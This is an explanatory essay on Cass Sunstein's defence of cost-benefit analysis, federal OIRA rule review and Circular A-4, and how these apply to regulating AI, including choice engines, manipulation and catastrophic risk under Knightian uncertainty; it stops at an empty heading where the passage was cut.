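# Cass Sunstein on cost-benefit analysis and the regulation of artificial intelligence

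## The cost-benefit state and Sunstein's years reviewing federal rules

Cost-benefit analysis of regulation means estimating a rule's good and bad effects, in money where possible, and comparing the totals. Since 1981 American presidents have told federal agencies to do this before they issue a major rule. Cass Sunstein, a professor at Harvard Law School, has defended the practice for about thirty years, and for three of them he ran the White House office that oversees it. He has since applied it to artificial intelligence, and in September 2026 he called for a federal AI Regulatory Commission.

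Sunstein's 1996 paper *The Cost-Benefit State* gave a name to a government whose agencies must show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. From September 2009 to August 2012, under President Obama, he was administrator of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that reviews significant federal rules. He then returned to Harvard and to writing, and later held a post at the Department of Homeland Security under President Biden.

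Part of Sunstein's case for cost-benefit analysis is psychological. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, so a widely reported accident can lead them to demand costly rules against a small risk, while a larger risk without memorable victims gets little attention. Officials are less prone to both errors if they have to write down how many people a hazard kills and how many of them a rule would save. Sunstein considers this a better discipline than the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a serious danger before anyone has proved it.

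Sunstein also wants officials to consider the consequences of their rules. In *Some Costs & Benefits of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2021), he criticizes "expressivism", by which he means regulating to affirm a value without asking whether the rule does any good. If a car-safety rule prevents 300 deaths a year for $40 million, he sees little reason to object to it, even though unelected officials wrote it. He admits that politics can still reduce the analysis to an afterthought.

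### The legal basis

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how agencies make rules, does not explicitly require agencies to weigh costs and benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking*. The general requirement comes from presidents' executive orders. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 required that benefits "outweigh" costs. Bill Clinton replaced it in 1993 with Executive Order 12866, which is still the main order and requires that benefits "justify" costs. Obama's Executive Order 13563 of 2011 repeated that requirement and allowed agencies to consider values that are hard to measure, such as fairness and human dignity.

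Executive orders now require a rule's benefits to "justify" its costs rather than "outweigh" them, so agencies can give weight to benefits they cannot express in dollars. When the Department of Justice required more space for wheelchair users in new bathrooms, it acknowledged that the costs substantially exceeded the monetary benefits. It went ahead because users would gain safety and independence and would avoid humiliation. The orders also apply only as far as the law permits, so an agency must still issue a rule that Congress has required regardless of cost.

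### One rule through review

An imagined rule in Sunstein's 2021 essay illustrates the procedure. In it, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wants to cut fine particles in outdoor air, at a cost of $900 million a year.

EPA staff draft the rule and a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Order 12866 requires this analysis for any rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. (President Biden doubled that threshold in 2023, and President Trump revoked the change in January 2025.) The analysts expect the rule to prevent 100 deaths a year, which they value at $10 million each, and illnesses worth another $350 million. The benefits total $1.35 billion and the costs $900 million, for a net gain of $450 million. The analysts must then repeat the calculation for other options, such as a looser limit and a tighter one, because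 Order 13563 directs agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefits.

The $10 million is a "value of a statistical life". Economists derive such figures from what people pay, or accept, for small changes in risk. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds one chance in 10,000 of dying. Ten thousand of these workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and the added risk would kill one of them on average. The figure is a price for small reductions in risk across many people, not the worth of a particular person. Sunstein chose a round number for his example. He reports that prominent federal agencies used about $11 million as of 2021.

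The EPA now submits the draft to OIRA, which has 90 days to review it unless someone grants an extension. Sunstein (2013) describes the review in *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs*. OIRA had about 45 staff in his time, nearly all career officials. A staff member called a "desk officer" sends the draft around the White House and to any interested departments, which for an air rule might include Energy, Transportation, Agriculture and Justice. The Council of Economic Advisers may think the EPA's cost estimate is too low. The Department of Justice, which will have to defend the rule in court, may want a provision rewritten. The EPA can accept or refuse these suggestions. If the staff cannot agree, the dispute goes to assistant secretaries, then to deputy secretaries, and rarely to the president. Meanwhile, companies and campaign groups can ask OIRA for a meeting.

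Once review ends, the EPA publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invites public comments. It reads them, revises the rule and the analysis, and sends both back to OIRA for a second review before publishing the final rule. The final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so the agency cannot add something the public had no chance to comment on.

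Most rules change during OIRA review. Between January 2009 and August 2012, OIRA reviewed 2,304 regulatory actions. It approved 1,758 with changes and 320 without, and agencies withdrew 161.

### What the office taught him

Sunstein had written about OIRA for years before he ran it, and he says that much of what he thought he knew proved wrong or incomplete. Cost-benefit analysis does not dominate the office's reviews, he writes, though even close observers often assume it does. More than 80 percent of the rules that reached OIRA fell below the threshold for a full impact analysis. Of the 54 economically significant rules of fiscal year 2011, 30 mainly moved public money from one group to another, and agencies do not usually attempt a full account of the social costs and benefits of such rules.

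Sunstein came to see OIRA chiefly as an "information aggregator". The Department of Agriculture knows how a rule will affect farmers, the Department of Energy knows about power plants, and a small manufacturer may know that a deadline is impossible to meet. In his view, OIRA's job is to get this knowledge to the agency writing the rule before it makes a mistake. Delays usually mean that specialists somewhere in government have not yet resolved a technical or legal question.

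Other observers of the office disputed Sunstein's account. Rabinowitz (2013), in *Former Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Administrator Paints Unrecognizably Rosy Picture*, objected that agencies and public interest advocates describe what happens behind closed doors very differently. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Who Is Running OIRA?* draws on Sunstein's memoir, *Simpler*, for evidence of the administrator's power. In the memoir, a Cabinet member arrives at his office and announces, "I work for Cass Sunstein," though Sunstein adds that this was not true. In 2011 he signed a letter returning an ozone rule to the EPA, on Obama's instructions. The *New York Times* linked that decision to the coming election, but Sunstein maintains that it was made on the merits.

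The review statistics are consistent with both accounts, since "approved with changes" covers anything from a corrected comma to a much weaker rule and does not show who asked for the change. Sunstein calls his article impressionistic. He is more persuasive on the narrower complaint that industry gets its way through meetings. Businesses do request far more of them than public interest groups, and he grants that officials could drift toward the views they hear most often. But he cannot remember a meeting that produced entirely new information, since the arguments made there had already arrived in written comments or from other agencies. However, well-organized interests also have an advantage in written comments.

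### The knowledge problem and "We Test"

Even someone good at collecting information can gather only what somebody already knows. In *We Test*, Sunstein (2022) recalls praising cost-benefit analysis to a working group that included people from Silicon Valley. The head of a large company answered that his firm did not and could not use it. Sunstein wondered how a company could make decisions that way, and the executive explained, "We test."

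The anecdote reflects an argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who said that central planners fail because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people. Regulators face a version of this "knowledge problem" because they lack information they need to predict what a rule will do, such as how much a slight further drop in particle levels would improve people's health and what it would cost. Sunstein agrees with Hayek only in part. Hayek held that statistics by their nature cannot capture local circumstances, a claim Sunstein calls a "mystification" when applied to regulation. An agency can find out how many refrigerator makers an efficiency rule would affect and roughly what they would pay.

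Agencies' past estimates have often been wrong. The economist Winston Harrington compared predicted with actual benefit-cost ratios for 61 rules and found that the prediction was about right for 16, too low for 24 and too high for 21. A 2005 OMB overview of 47 case studies found that agencies had overestimated benefits 40 percent of the time and underestimated them 2 percent of the time. They had overestimated the benefit-cost ratio in 47 percent of cases and underestimated it in 30 percent. Sunstein concludes that agencies make many mistakes but show no systematic bias. That fits Harrington's ratios, in which errors in costs and benefits tend to cancel, but it fits the OMB figures on benefits poorly. Sunstein acknowledges that all these studies cover a tiny share of the rules in force.

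One of the three remedies Sunstein proposes is to treat public comment as a search for facts. He finds little value in comments that only praise or condemn a proposed rule, and he considers experiments with plain-language websites a failure, noting that some of the comments they drew were of this kind. The danger is that the most competent comments will come from people with money at stake.

Another remedy is to measure a rule's effects after a few years, or within weeks using modern data, and use the results to fix the rule and improve future forecasts.

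Sunstein thinks the most promising remedy is to test before regulating, ideally with randomized trials like those for new drugs. His example is the ban on phoning while driving. Laboratory studies suggested that phone use quadruples the risk of a crash, but researchers found no rise in accidents on real roads after 9 p.m., when cheaper rates led people to call more. Trials could also compare different fuel-economy labels, or cameras with mirrors for reversing.

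Sunstein concedes that law, cost, fairness and sample size will often make it hard to test a rule in a trial. Trials are also poorly suited to rules against rare disasters, because they need outcomes frequent enough to count. When information is poor, he also favors taxes and disclosure over detailed commands, since they leave more of the decision to people who know their own circumstances, and sometimes he would have the regulator do nothing.

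### Money and welfare

Another objection would hold even if regulators had perfect information. Monetary totals can miss what a rule does to people's lives, and they do not show who bears the losses. Sunstein makes this point himself by adding facts to the imagined air rule. Most of the people it saves are over eighty. Three thousand workers lose their jobs, and the EPA cannot rule out long-term unemployment for many of them. The health gains go disproportionately to poor communities and people of color. Standard practice leaves all of this out of the totals. The $900 million, meanwhile, comes to about $4.50 each if 200 million people share it, an amount hardly any of them would notice.

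Analysts value a benefit by what people would pay for it, which is a flawed measure because it depends on how much money they have. A rich person may offer $2,000 for something that barely matters to her, while a poor person can offer only $20 for something that matters a great deal. The measure is also flawed because people mispredict what will make them happy.

Sunstein accepts nearly all of this criticism, but replies that cost-benefit analysis is a proxy for welfare and that officials do not yet have a better one. They could instead ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, but the EPA cannot use a survey to learn how much happier people become when ozone falls from 70 to 60 parts per billion. Willingness to pay at least reflects whatever people care about, for whatever reason. He would therefore keep the method and have agencies separately consider jobs, children's lives and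 the distribution of costs and benefits. A rule that costs wealthy people $1 billion and brings coal miners $950 million in benefits might deserve to go ahead, but a rule with the same cost that brings poor people only $100 would not. He offers no formula for the cases in between, so officials must still rely on the judgment that the numbers were supposed to constrain.

Some critics would drop cost-benefit analysis for whole classes of rules. *Reforming regulation*, the Hamilton Project's announcement of an October 2026 event, describes a proposal by Greg Leiserson of the Tax Law Center at New York University to end cost-benefit requirements for tax and transfer rules, including Social Security rules. Leiserson argues that the conventions of the analysis make no sense for these rules and slow and distort the work on them.

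### The guidance now in force

Agencies write impact analyses using Circular A-4, an OMB document that has changed twice in three years. The version now in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 with one that, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*, included guidance on how to analyze the way a rule's effects are distributed and when to count effects abroad. The 2023 version also lowered the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which analysts mark down future costs and benefits, to 2 percent, from the 3 and 7 percent used in the 2003 circular. The choice of rate matters a great deal for rules with distant payoffs. A benefit of $100 fifty years away is worth about $37 today at 2 percent, $23 at 3 percent and $3 at 7 percent.

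President Trump ordered the 2023 version revoked on January 31, 2025. OMB's published list of memoranda shows that OMB rescinded that version and reinstated the older circular on February 12, 2025, and includes no further memorandum on the circular up to June 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis Under the Trump Administration* (2025) describes agencies substantially failing to follow the circular, a problem neither version would be likely to fix.

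Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi (2026) report in *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* that the administration has also directed agencies to repeal or trim rules based on whether a statute requires them, without regard to costs and benefits. An October 2025 memorandum cut OIRA's time for reviewing some deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, or to 14 in certain cases. Shapiro (2025), a former government policy analyst, argues in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that a future president who favors regulation now has little reason to insist on detailed analysis either, and that the practice may survive only outside the executive branch. OIRA still reviews new rules. OMB's *Pending EO 12866 Regulatory Review* lists a Homeland Security fee rule that arrived on August 20, 2026, and since February 2025 presidential policy has extended review to the independent agencies.

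## What an impact analysis of an AI rule would count

An agency that wanted to restrict AI would have to list what the country gains and loses from the rule. Any harm from AI that the rule prevents counts as a benefit, while any good that AI would otherwise have done counts as a cost, along with whatever companies spend to comply. Sunstein has written about both the harm and the good that AI can do.

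### Less biased and less erratic decisions

In *Imperfect Oracle* (2025), Sunstein argues that AI can make better judgments than people because it avoids two kinds of error, bias and noise. Bias pushes judgments in a predictable direction, like a scale that always overstates people's weight. Noise is unwanted variation, as when someone would decide the same case differently on Monday and on Friday.

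His main example is bail. In a lecture on the Blog of the APA, *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), he describes an algorithm that Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues built to predict which defendants will flee or commit crimes if released before trial. It uses only information that the judges also had. The researchers estimated that it could cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the jail rate by up to 41.9 percent without adding to crime. Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1 percent, and police rearrested 62.7 percent of those released. Sunstein thinks judges make this mistake because they give too much weight to the current charge, so a dangerous person looks safe when the latest offense is minor. In a talk on the book, he cited another study in which only 10 percent of judges did better than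 an algorithm (Harvard Law School, *What AI’s good at and what it’s not*).

If a rule kept courts from using such a bail program, the agency would count the crimes the program would have prevented as a cost. A rule on testing large general-purpose models would not affect bail programs, so the agency should not count those crimes as a cost of that rule.

The Nation (2026) objects that AI in the courts will be as biased as human judges because it repeats the racism already in the justice system. The bail algorithm predicts flight and crime rather than what a judge would do, so it need not copy judges' habits. It can still pick up bias from police decisions about whom to arrest, which produce much of the data. A notice in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, complains that *Noise*, an earlier book Sunstein co-wrote, glosses over how AI works.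 That matters for claims about noise because a fixed formula gives the same defendant the same score every time, while a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two tries.

Sunstein says AI predicts poorly when outcomes depend on how people influence one another. In the Blog of the APA lecture, he describes an experiment that divided about 7,000 visitors to a music site into eight groups. Visitors could see how often others in their group had downloaded each of 48 unknown songs. Almost any song could become a hit in one group and flop in another, depending on the first few downloads. He also says AI may not foresee technological breakthroughs, so an agency cannot count on AI to supply the missing numbers in an analysis of AI.

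### A Choice Engine and one car

AI could also help people shop. Sunstein uses the term "Choice Engine" for a tool, often powered by AI, that recommends or selects options for a consumer. In *Brave New World* (2024), he imagines a buyer who can pay $800 more for a fuel-efficient car that will save her $8,000 over ten years. She tells the engine how large a car she needs, whether she likes hybrids and what else she cares about. The engine compares prices and running costs, labels a few cars Good, Better and Best, and explains the ranking. She can ask to see other cars or have the engine include the damage from carbon emissions at, say, $100 a ton.

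Without help, she might reject the efficient car because of "present bias", the tendency to give today's costs too much weight relative to later ones. Her loss would be an internality, a harm that people do to their future selves through error or bias.

Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues that measured this tendency. Car buyers valued a dollar of future fuel costs, already discounted at 4 percent a year, at only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. Even these buyers would choose the car in Sunstein's example, which costs $800 more and saves $800 a year for ten years. Those savings are worth about $6,500 today, and someone who counts 16 cents on the dollar would still value them at about $1,040. A choice engine matters more when the savings are smaller. If they were worth $2,000 today, these buyers would value them at $320 to $780 and refuse the car, which would leave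 them $1,200 worse off. An impact analysis could multiply that loss by the number of buyers a choice engine would help.

Economists disagree about whether to count the loss. On the conventional view, a buyer who prefers a faster car has made a choice, and the fuel savings she gave up are no reason for the government to intervene. The evidence is also divided. Some studies find that buyers respond strongly to gasoline prices, while another finds that many people refuse hybrids that would save them money and have no obvious drawback. Sunstein accepts that regulators must demonstrate present bias rather than assume it. Counting private savings can greatly increase a rule's estimated benefits. Under Obama, the Department of Transportation projected $633 billion in benefits from fuel-economy standards, and 84 percent of that was money drivers would save on fuel.

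### Why the law might require one

Sunstein wants the law to authorize or even require Choice Engines because labels and mandates treat everyone alike. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than those who need help. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing graphic warnings on sugary drinks. A fuel-economy standard applies even to the cars of people who hardly drive. An engine can give each person different advice and leave the decision to her. Sunstein therefore presents it as an alternative to a mandate, or as a way to help people choose among the cars a mandate allows.

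Sunstein's model is the retirement plan. Many American employers automatically enroll workers in a plan, often a diversified index fund, and let them switch. A choice engine could pick a plan to suit each worker's age and circumstances. It could then offer alternatives, make a worker click several times before choosing a plan with high fees, or forbid that choice. Sunstein favors a high degree of freedom. He leaves open who would build an engine if one were required and which sellers would have to offer it.

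In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein defends personalized choice engines by drawing on John Stuart Mill and Hayek, who based freedom of choice partly on what individuals know about their own lives. He argues that an engine can respect that freedom while correcting mistakes. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the right to refuse advice is not enough. Mill also thought that people develop judgment by choosing, so someone who defers to an engine for ten years may lose the ability to disagree with it. The essay cites high-school students who scored 48 percent higher on practice work with ChatGPT and 17 percent lower on exams without it. This is good evidence about schoolwork, where practice is the purpose, but weaker evidence about car buying, which most people do too rarely to become good at.

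The Cosmos Institute essay is stronger on who decides what counts as a bias. A buyer who takes the fast car may be short-sighted or may love driving, and the engine's designers have to decide which. Sunstein concedes that the idea of present bias rests on a philosophical judgment that a person's later self is the same person. An agency could describe a loss of independent judgment in words, as the Department of Justice did with humiliation in its bathroom rule, but would struggle to put a price on it.

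### Manipulation and the safeguards

A seller can use the same knowledge of a buyer's weaknesses against her. In 2024 Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It listed ten techniques, such as showing a much more expensive car first and quoting the monthly payment instead of the full price. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter of his book *Manipulation*, he warns that self-interested companies may use Choice Engines to exploit ignorance and bias. Even without bad intent, an engine that has only a person's age and income may give crude advice, and language models show some human biases themselves.

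An agency can measure part of this harm the same way it measures the benefit. If a seller's engine steers the buyer away from the efficient car, she loses the same $1,200, and the agency can count that amount as a benefit of a rule that prevents the loss. Sunstein also treats manipulation as a wrong in itself. He discussed the case for a legal right not to be manipulated in an October 2025 interview, *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (Conversations with Tyler).

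Sunstein would start by updating existing consumer protection law for AI and borrowing restrictions that other scholars have proposed for retirement plans. The law could bar hidden fees and "dominated" options, which are worse than an available alternative in some respect and better in none. Regulators would check whether a choice engine presents its options deceptively. A ban on dominated options is attractive because officials can apply it without knowing consumers' tastes, but it would not stop an engine from promoting an overpriced car with slightly nicer seats.

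An analysis of a ban on all personalized advice would have to count the people who lose good advice as well as those who avoid bad advice. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) argue that personalization brings consumers many benefits and that unsophisticated consumers are the most vulnerable to its abuse.

### Rare and distant catastrophes

Catastrophes, unlike bad purchases, happen too rarely for an agency to estimate them. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023) argued in *LawAI’s thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis* that standard guidance can lead analysts to leave them out. Their comment, for the Institute for Law and AI, concerned the draft of the 2023 Circular A-4. The draft told agencies to cover the important effects "likely to result" from a rule, and an analyst could take that as permission to ignore a disaster with one chance in a thousand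 of happening.

Winter and colleagues asked OMB to say that "likely" effects include very improbable catastrophes, and to set a minimum number of years for every analysis to cover. They also wanted full review of any rule that might raise or lower a catastrophic risk, even if its yearly cost fell below the usual threshold. Their examples of possibly irreversible acts include releasing an advanced AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

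The discount rate matters even more here than in ordinary rules. Suppose a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage a century from now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The expected loss is $1 billion. Its value today is about $138 million at a discount rate of 2 percent, $52 million at 3 percent and $1.2 million at 7 percent. A rule that removed the danger for $100 million would pass a cost-benefit test at 2 percent but fail at 3 or 7 percent.

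Winter and colleagues suggested a discount rate of zero for irreversible harm. Analysts discount future resources because resources held today can be invested to produce more later, but that reasoning fails when a resource is permanently lost. Sunstein and Arden Rowell warned in 2007 that a zero rate can justify postponing protection, since society could always invest the money and protect more people later. Their warning has less force when the harm is irreversible, because later spending cannot undo it.

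OMB did not go that far. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* shows that OMB raised the default discount rate from 1.7 percent in the draft to 2 percent in the final version. The 2003 circular, now back in force, lets agencies add an estimate at a lower rate when a rule affects future generations, so an agency could still show the larger figure alongside the estimates at the circular's higher standard rates.

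### Breakeven analysis

An agency can often say only that a benefit lies within a range. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) calls this bounded uncertainty. He recommends breakeven analysis, which means asking how large the uncertain benefits must be for a rule to be worth its cost.

Suppose a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits range from $150 million to $5 billion, and nobody can say which part of the range is more likely. Even the lowest estimate is $50 million above the break-even point, so the rule should proceed.

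In Sunstein's other example, a technology, such as certain uses of AI, imposes costs of $500 million and brings benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. A ban would be a mistake because it would avoid $500 million in harm but give up at least $600 million in benefits. A narrower safety rule that prevented $200 million of the harm at a cost of $50 million would still be worth having.

These cases are easy because the costs and benefits do not overlap. If the lowest estimate for the cybersecurity rule were $50 million instead of $150 million, the rule might lose $50 million or gain $4.9 billion, and the agency would need to know something about the odds. Suppose for simplicity that only the two extreme outcomes are possible, and call the chance of the high one *p*. The rule breaks even, in millions of dollars, when

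5,000*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 100,

which gives a *p* of about 1 percent. If experts agree that the chance is at least 2 percent, the rule should go ahead. If they will say only that it lies between 0.1 and 5 percent, the method gives no answer.

Sunstein describes a harder case, in which a technology's costs and benefits could each be anywhere from zero to $900 billion. In another version, the costs could extend to human extinction and the benefits to $2 trillion. If nobody can assign any probabilities to these outcomes, which is pure Knightian uncertainty, the agency cannot use breakeven analysis to decide what to do.

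### Could the analysis block an AI rule?

In mid-2024 a researcher concluded that the required analysis was unlikely to block a rule on frontier AI, the most capable models, even though gaps like these make the value of avoiding a disaster harder to estimate than compliance costs. The researcher read the literature, interviewed administrative lawyers, and considered everyone who could stop a rule, from the agency itself to OIRA and the courts. Many of the judgments behind the conclusion rested on only two to four sources or conversations.

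Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during OIRA review, close to the share when Sunstein ran the office, and OIRA returns fewer than 1 percent. Economic objections explain only some of the withdrawals, because agencies also withdraw rules for political and legal reasons. But the figures don't show how many rules agencies weaken during review or never submit.

Many analyses also contain too few numbers to determine whether a rule survives. Agencies quantified at least some costs and some benefits for only 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018. About 30 percent of rules challenged in court fail, but most challenges concern law or procedure. On the economics, judges mainly ask whether the agency gave a reasonable explanation. Sunstein argued in 2018 that a $600 million rule to reduce the risk of a financial crisis should survive in court even without a breakeven analysis,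 because a crisis would be so costly. An agency could make the same argument for a rule to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

The researcher was least sure about the courts and about a change of president, and both have since altered the outlook. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. An agency that relies on an old law to regulate AI is now more likely to lose in court, however good its economic analysis. The study also described an administration that favored regulation. *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline* (Korte, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had 702 deregulatory actions in preparation by July 2026. *Regulatory Blind Spots* (Farber, 2026) finds that the administration's agencies overlook key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. They could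 treat an AI rule the same way, even if its original analysis was sound.

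## Regulating AI when the probability of catastrophe is unknown

When breakeven analysis is inconclusive, an official needs another way to decide. Sunstein looked for one in his 2024 paper on Knightian uncertainty. He called parts of it a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Officials face what economists call risk when they can state a probability, such as a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. They face bounded uncertainty when they know only a range, perhaps 1 to 10 percent, as in the breakeven examples. They face Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, when they can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign a probability to any of them. These situations differ by degree, since a range of 1.99 to 2 percent is close to a known risk and a range of 1 to 99 percent is close to knowing nothing.

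Sometimes officials cannot even list the possible outcomes. Sunstein calls this ignorance and mostly sets it aside. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider it the main obstacle to analyzing the most capable AI, because analysts have not yet imagined many of the disasters whose probability they would need to estimate. They also describe a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future dangers only from past ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes distrusted the same habit, which Sunstein illustrates with someone who reasons that AI will do no horrific harm because earlier technologies did none.

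Sunstein doubts any estimate of the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years, and sees no basis for choosing among 10, 20, 40 and 60 percent. Frequentists, who derive probabilities from how often something has happened, have no record to draw on. Bayesians, who treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence arrives, can always name a number, but he thinks they lack the evidence to support one. More generally, he says, people may be unable to assign odds because an event is new, the parts of a system interact unpredictably, or too many factors affect the result.

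*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. An article in Lawfare accepts that a 10 percent figure is only experts' best guess, but argues that regulators can act before anyone has measured the danger precisely.

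The survey shows what researchers believe, but Sunstein asks what could justify those beliefs. He quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who pointed out that a political scientist could be pressed to give the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, though nobody would act on the answer. The comparison seems too harsh for AI, because researchers have more evidence to work with. They can test current models for dangerous abilities and track how those abilities change. That evidence may support a wide range of probabilities, even if it cannot support a single figure.

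When probabilities are unknown, one old approach is to treat every outcome as equally likely. Sunstein rejects this as arbitrary. The result depends on how the outcomes are listed. For example, an official who lists "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" gets a 50 percent chance of catastrophe. If she splits "no catastrophe" into fast and slow economic growth, the chance drops to 33 percent, even though she has learned nothing new.

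### Maximin and the defense of precaution

The maximin rule requires no probabilities. An official who follows it chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of allowing a technology is extinction and the worst outcome of banning it is slower growth, she bans it.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known defense of the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. He thought maximin made sense when the chooser cannot assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options. Rawls considered maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances and thought it worked best when all three conditions held to the highest degree.

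In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to defend a limited version of the precautionary principle. Sunstein repeats Gardiner's opening example, in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knew that the bullet was extremely unlikely might choose A, but someone who knew nothing about the odds would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

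Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic, so that officials need not guard against every imaginable disaster. He thought climate change met Rawls's conditions because the climate is too complex for anyone to estimate the odds reliably, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions. He said much the same of genetically modified crops, and Elster had made a similar argument about nuclear power in 1983. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date, and he takes this as a warning about applying such arguments to particular technologies.

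### Four objections

Sunstein considers four objections to maximin, in what he regards as ascending order of force.

Critics first object that the argument is trivial, since society should obviously pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe. Sunstein largely agrees. Real disputes arise because precautions are expensive, and Rawls's second condition then fails because people do care about what they would give up. Drastic cuts in emissions would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would mean giving up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Anyone who wants to use maximin in these cases must therefore argue that it is justified even when the sacrifice is large, which Sunstein finds far from obvious.

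The second objection, which economists raised against Rawls, is that only a person with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. In one example, the first option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second offers a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin favors the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that the example works only because it includes probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. He accepts a version of the objection for bounded uncertainty. If officials know that the chance of disaster lies between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, they would have to ignore how small it is to follow maximin strictly.

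The third objection is that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Milton Friedman held that economists may treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal those probabilities. For example, if a regulator who weighs only expected losses refuses to spend $1 billion on a rule that would certainly prevent a $1 trillion catastrophe, she is acting as if the chance of catastrophe were below 1 in 1,000.

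Sunstein accepts that people's choices reveal probabilities, but denies that those probabilities reflect knowledge. An observer could also infer odds from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Similarly, a person might be offered a draw from an urn of 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions, winning $1,000 for blue and losing $1,000 for green. An observer could learn nothing about how many balls are blue from the person's decision to draw.

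Sunstein is right about the urn, but Friedman's side can still ask what a regulator should do instead of choosing a number. If she refuses to state a probability, her decision will still imply one, and nobody will be able to question it. Sunstein relies on Elster, who said that being able to extract a probability from someone does not make it rational to act on it. That is a good reason to distrust the number, but a weaker reason to leave it out of an impact analysis, where critics could at least see how much depends on it.

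The last objection is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare. Regulators of food, workplaces and air pollution deal with repeated events and can count them. For a pandemic or climate change, they might still be able to put the chance of catastrophe between 2 and 30 percent. Sunstein concedes most of this. Gardiner's argument may then apply only to "exotic cases", but Sunstein thinks people are living with some of them now. He does not establish that AI is one. He says that some people appear to think AI creates a catastrophic danger of unknown probability, and he asks what would follow if they were right.

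### Comparing the sizes of outcomes

Sunstein's own proposal depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what society would lose by following maximin. Officials can often answer both questions without probabilities.

Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin favors the first because −5 is better than −6. That is a poor choice if the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and the difference between 10 and 15 matters a great deal. Maximin is much more attractive if going from −5 to −6 means the difference between life and death.

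In Sunstein's regulatory example, a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or a net loss of $10 million. An official following maximin would ban it to prevent the $10 million loss, even though the possible gain is 200 times as large. Sunstein thinks the official might reasonably allow it. When the worst cases are about equally bad, he would even consider "maximax", which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome.

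He calls this a rough cost-benefit analysis without probabilities, but a little algebra suggests that it depends on a weak assumption about them. Let *p* be the chance of the bad outcome, and suppose that only the two extreme outcomes are possible. In millions of dollars, the technology has a positive expected value when

2,000(1 − *p*) − 10*p* > 0,

or whenever *p* is below about 99.5 percent. An official can allow the technology without estimating *p*, but only if she is confident that the loss is not almost certain. In the example with 15 and −6, if both options have the same chance of their worst outcome, the riskier one is better on average as long as that chance is below about 83 percent. Comparing sizes works well when one side is so much larger that nearly any plausible odds give the same answer.

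The method also requires officials to judge at least roughly how much worse one outcome is than another. Sunstein acknowledges that they may find it hard to compare deaths in a pandemic with huge spending to control it. Extinction and a large rise in living standards are even harder to compare.

In another example of the danger of considering only worst cases, a society faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards of unknown probability. It also faces as many others that would be extremely bad but not catastrophic, some with a 90 percent chance of happening. Under maximin, it might spend so much on the first group, or even on a single hazard in it, that it has nothing left for dangers almost certain to occur. Sunstein finds some support for a middle course in experiments on how people would distribute income. Most participants wanted to raise the average while guaranteeing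 everyone a minimum, and few chose to maximize the income of the worst-off.

### Extraordinary gains and strong protection

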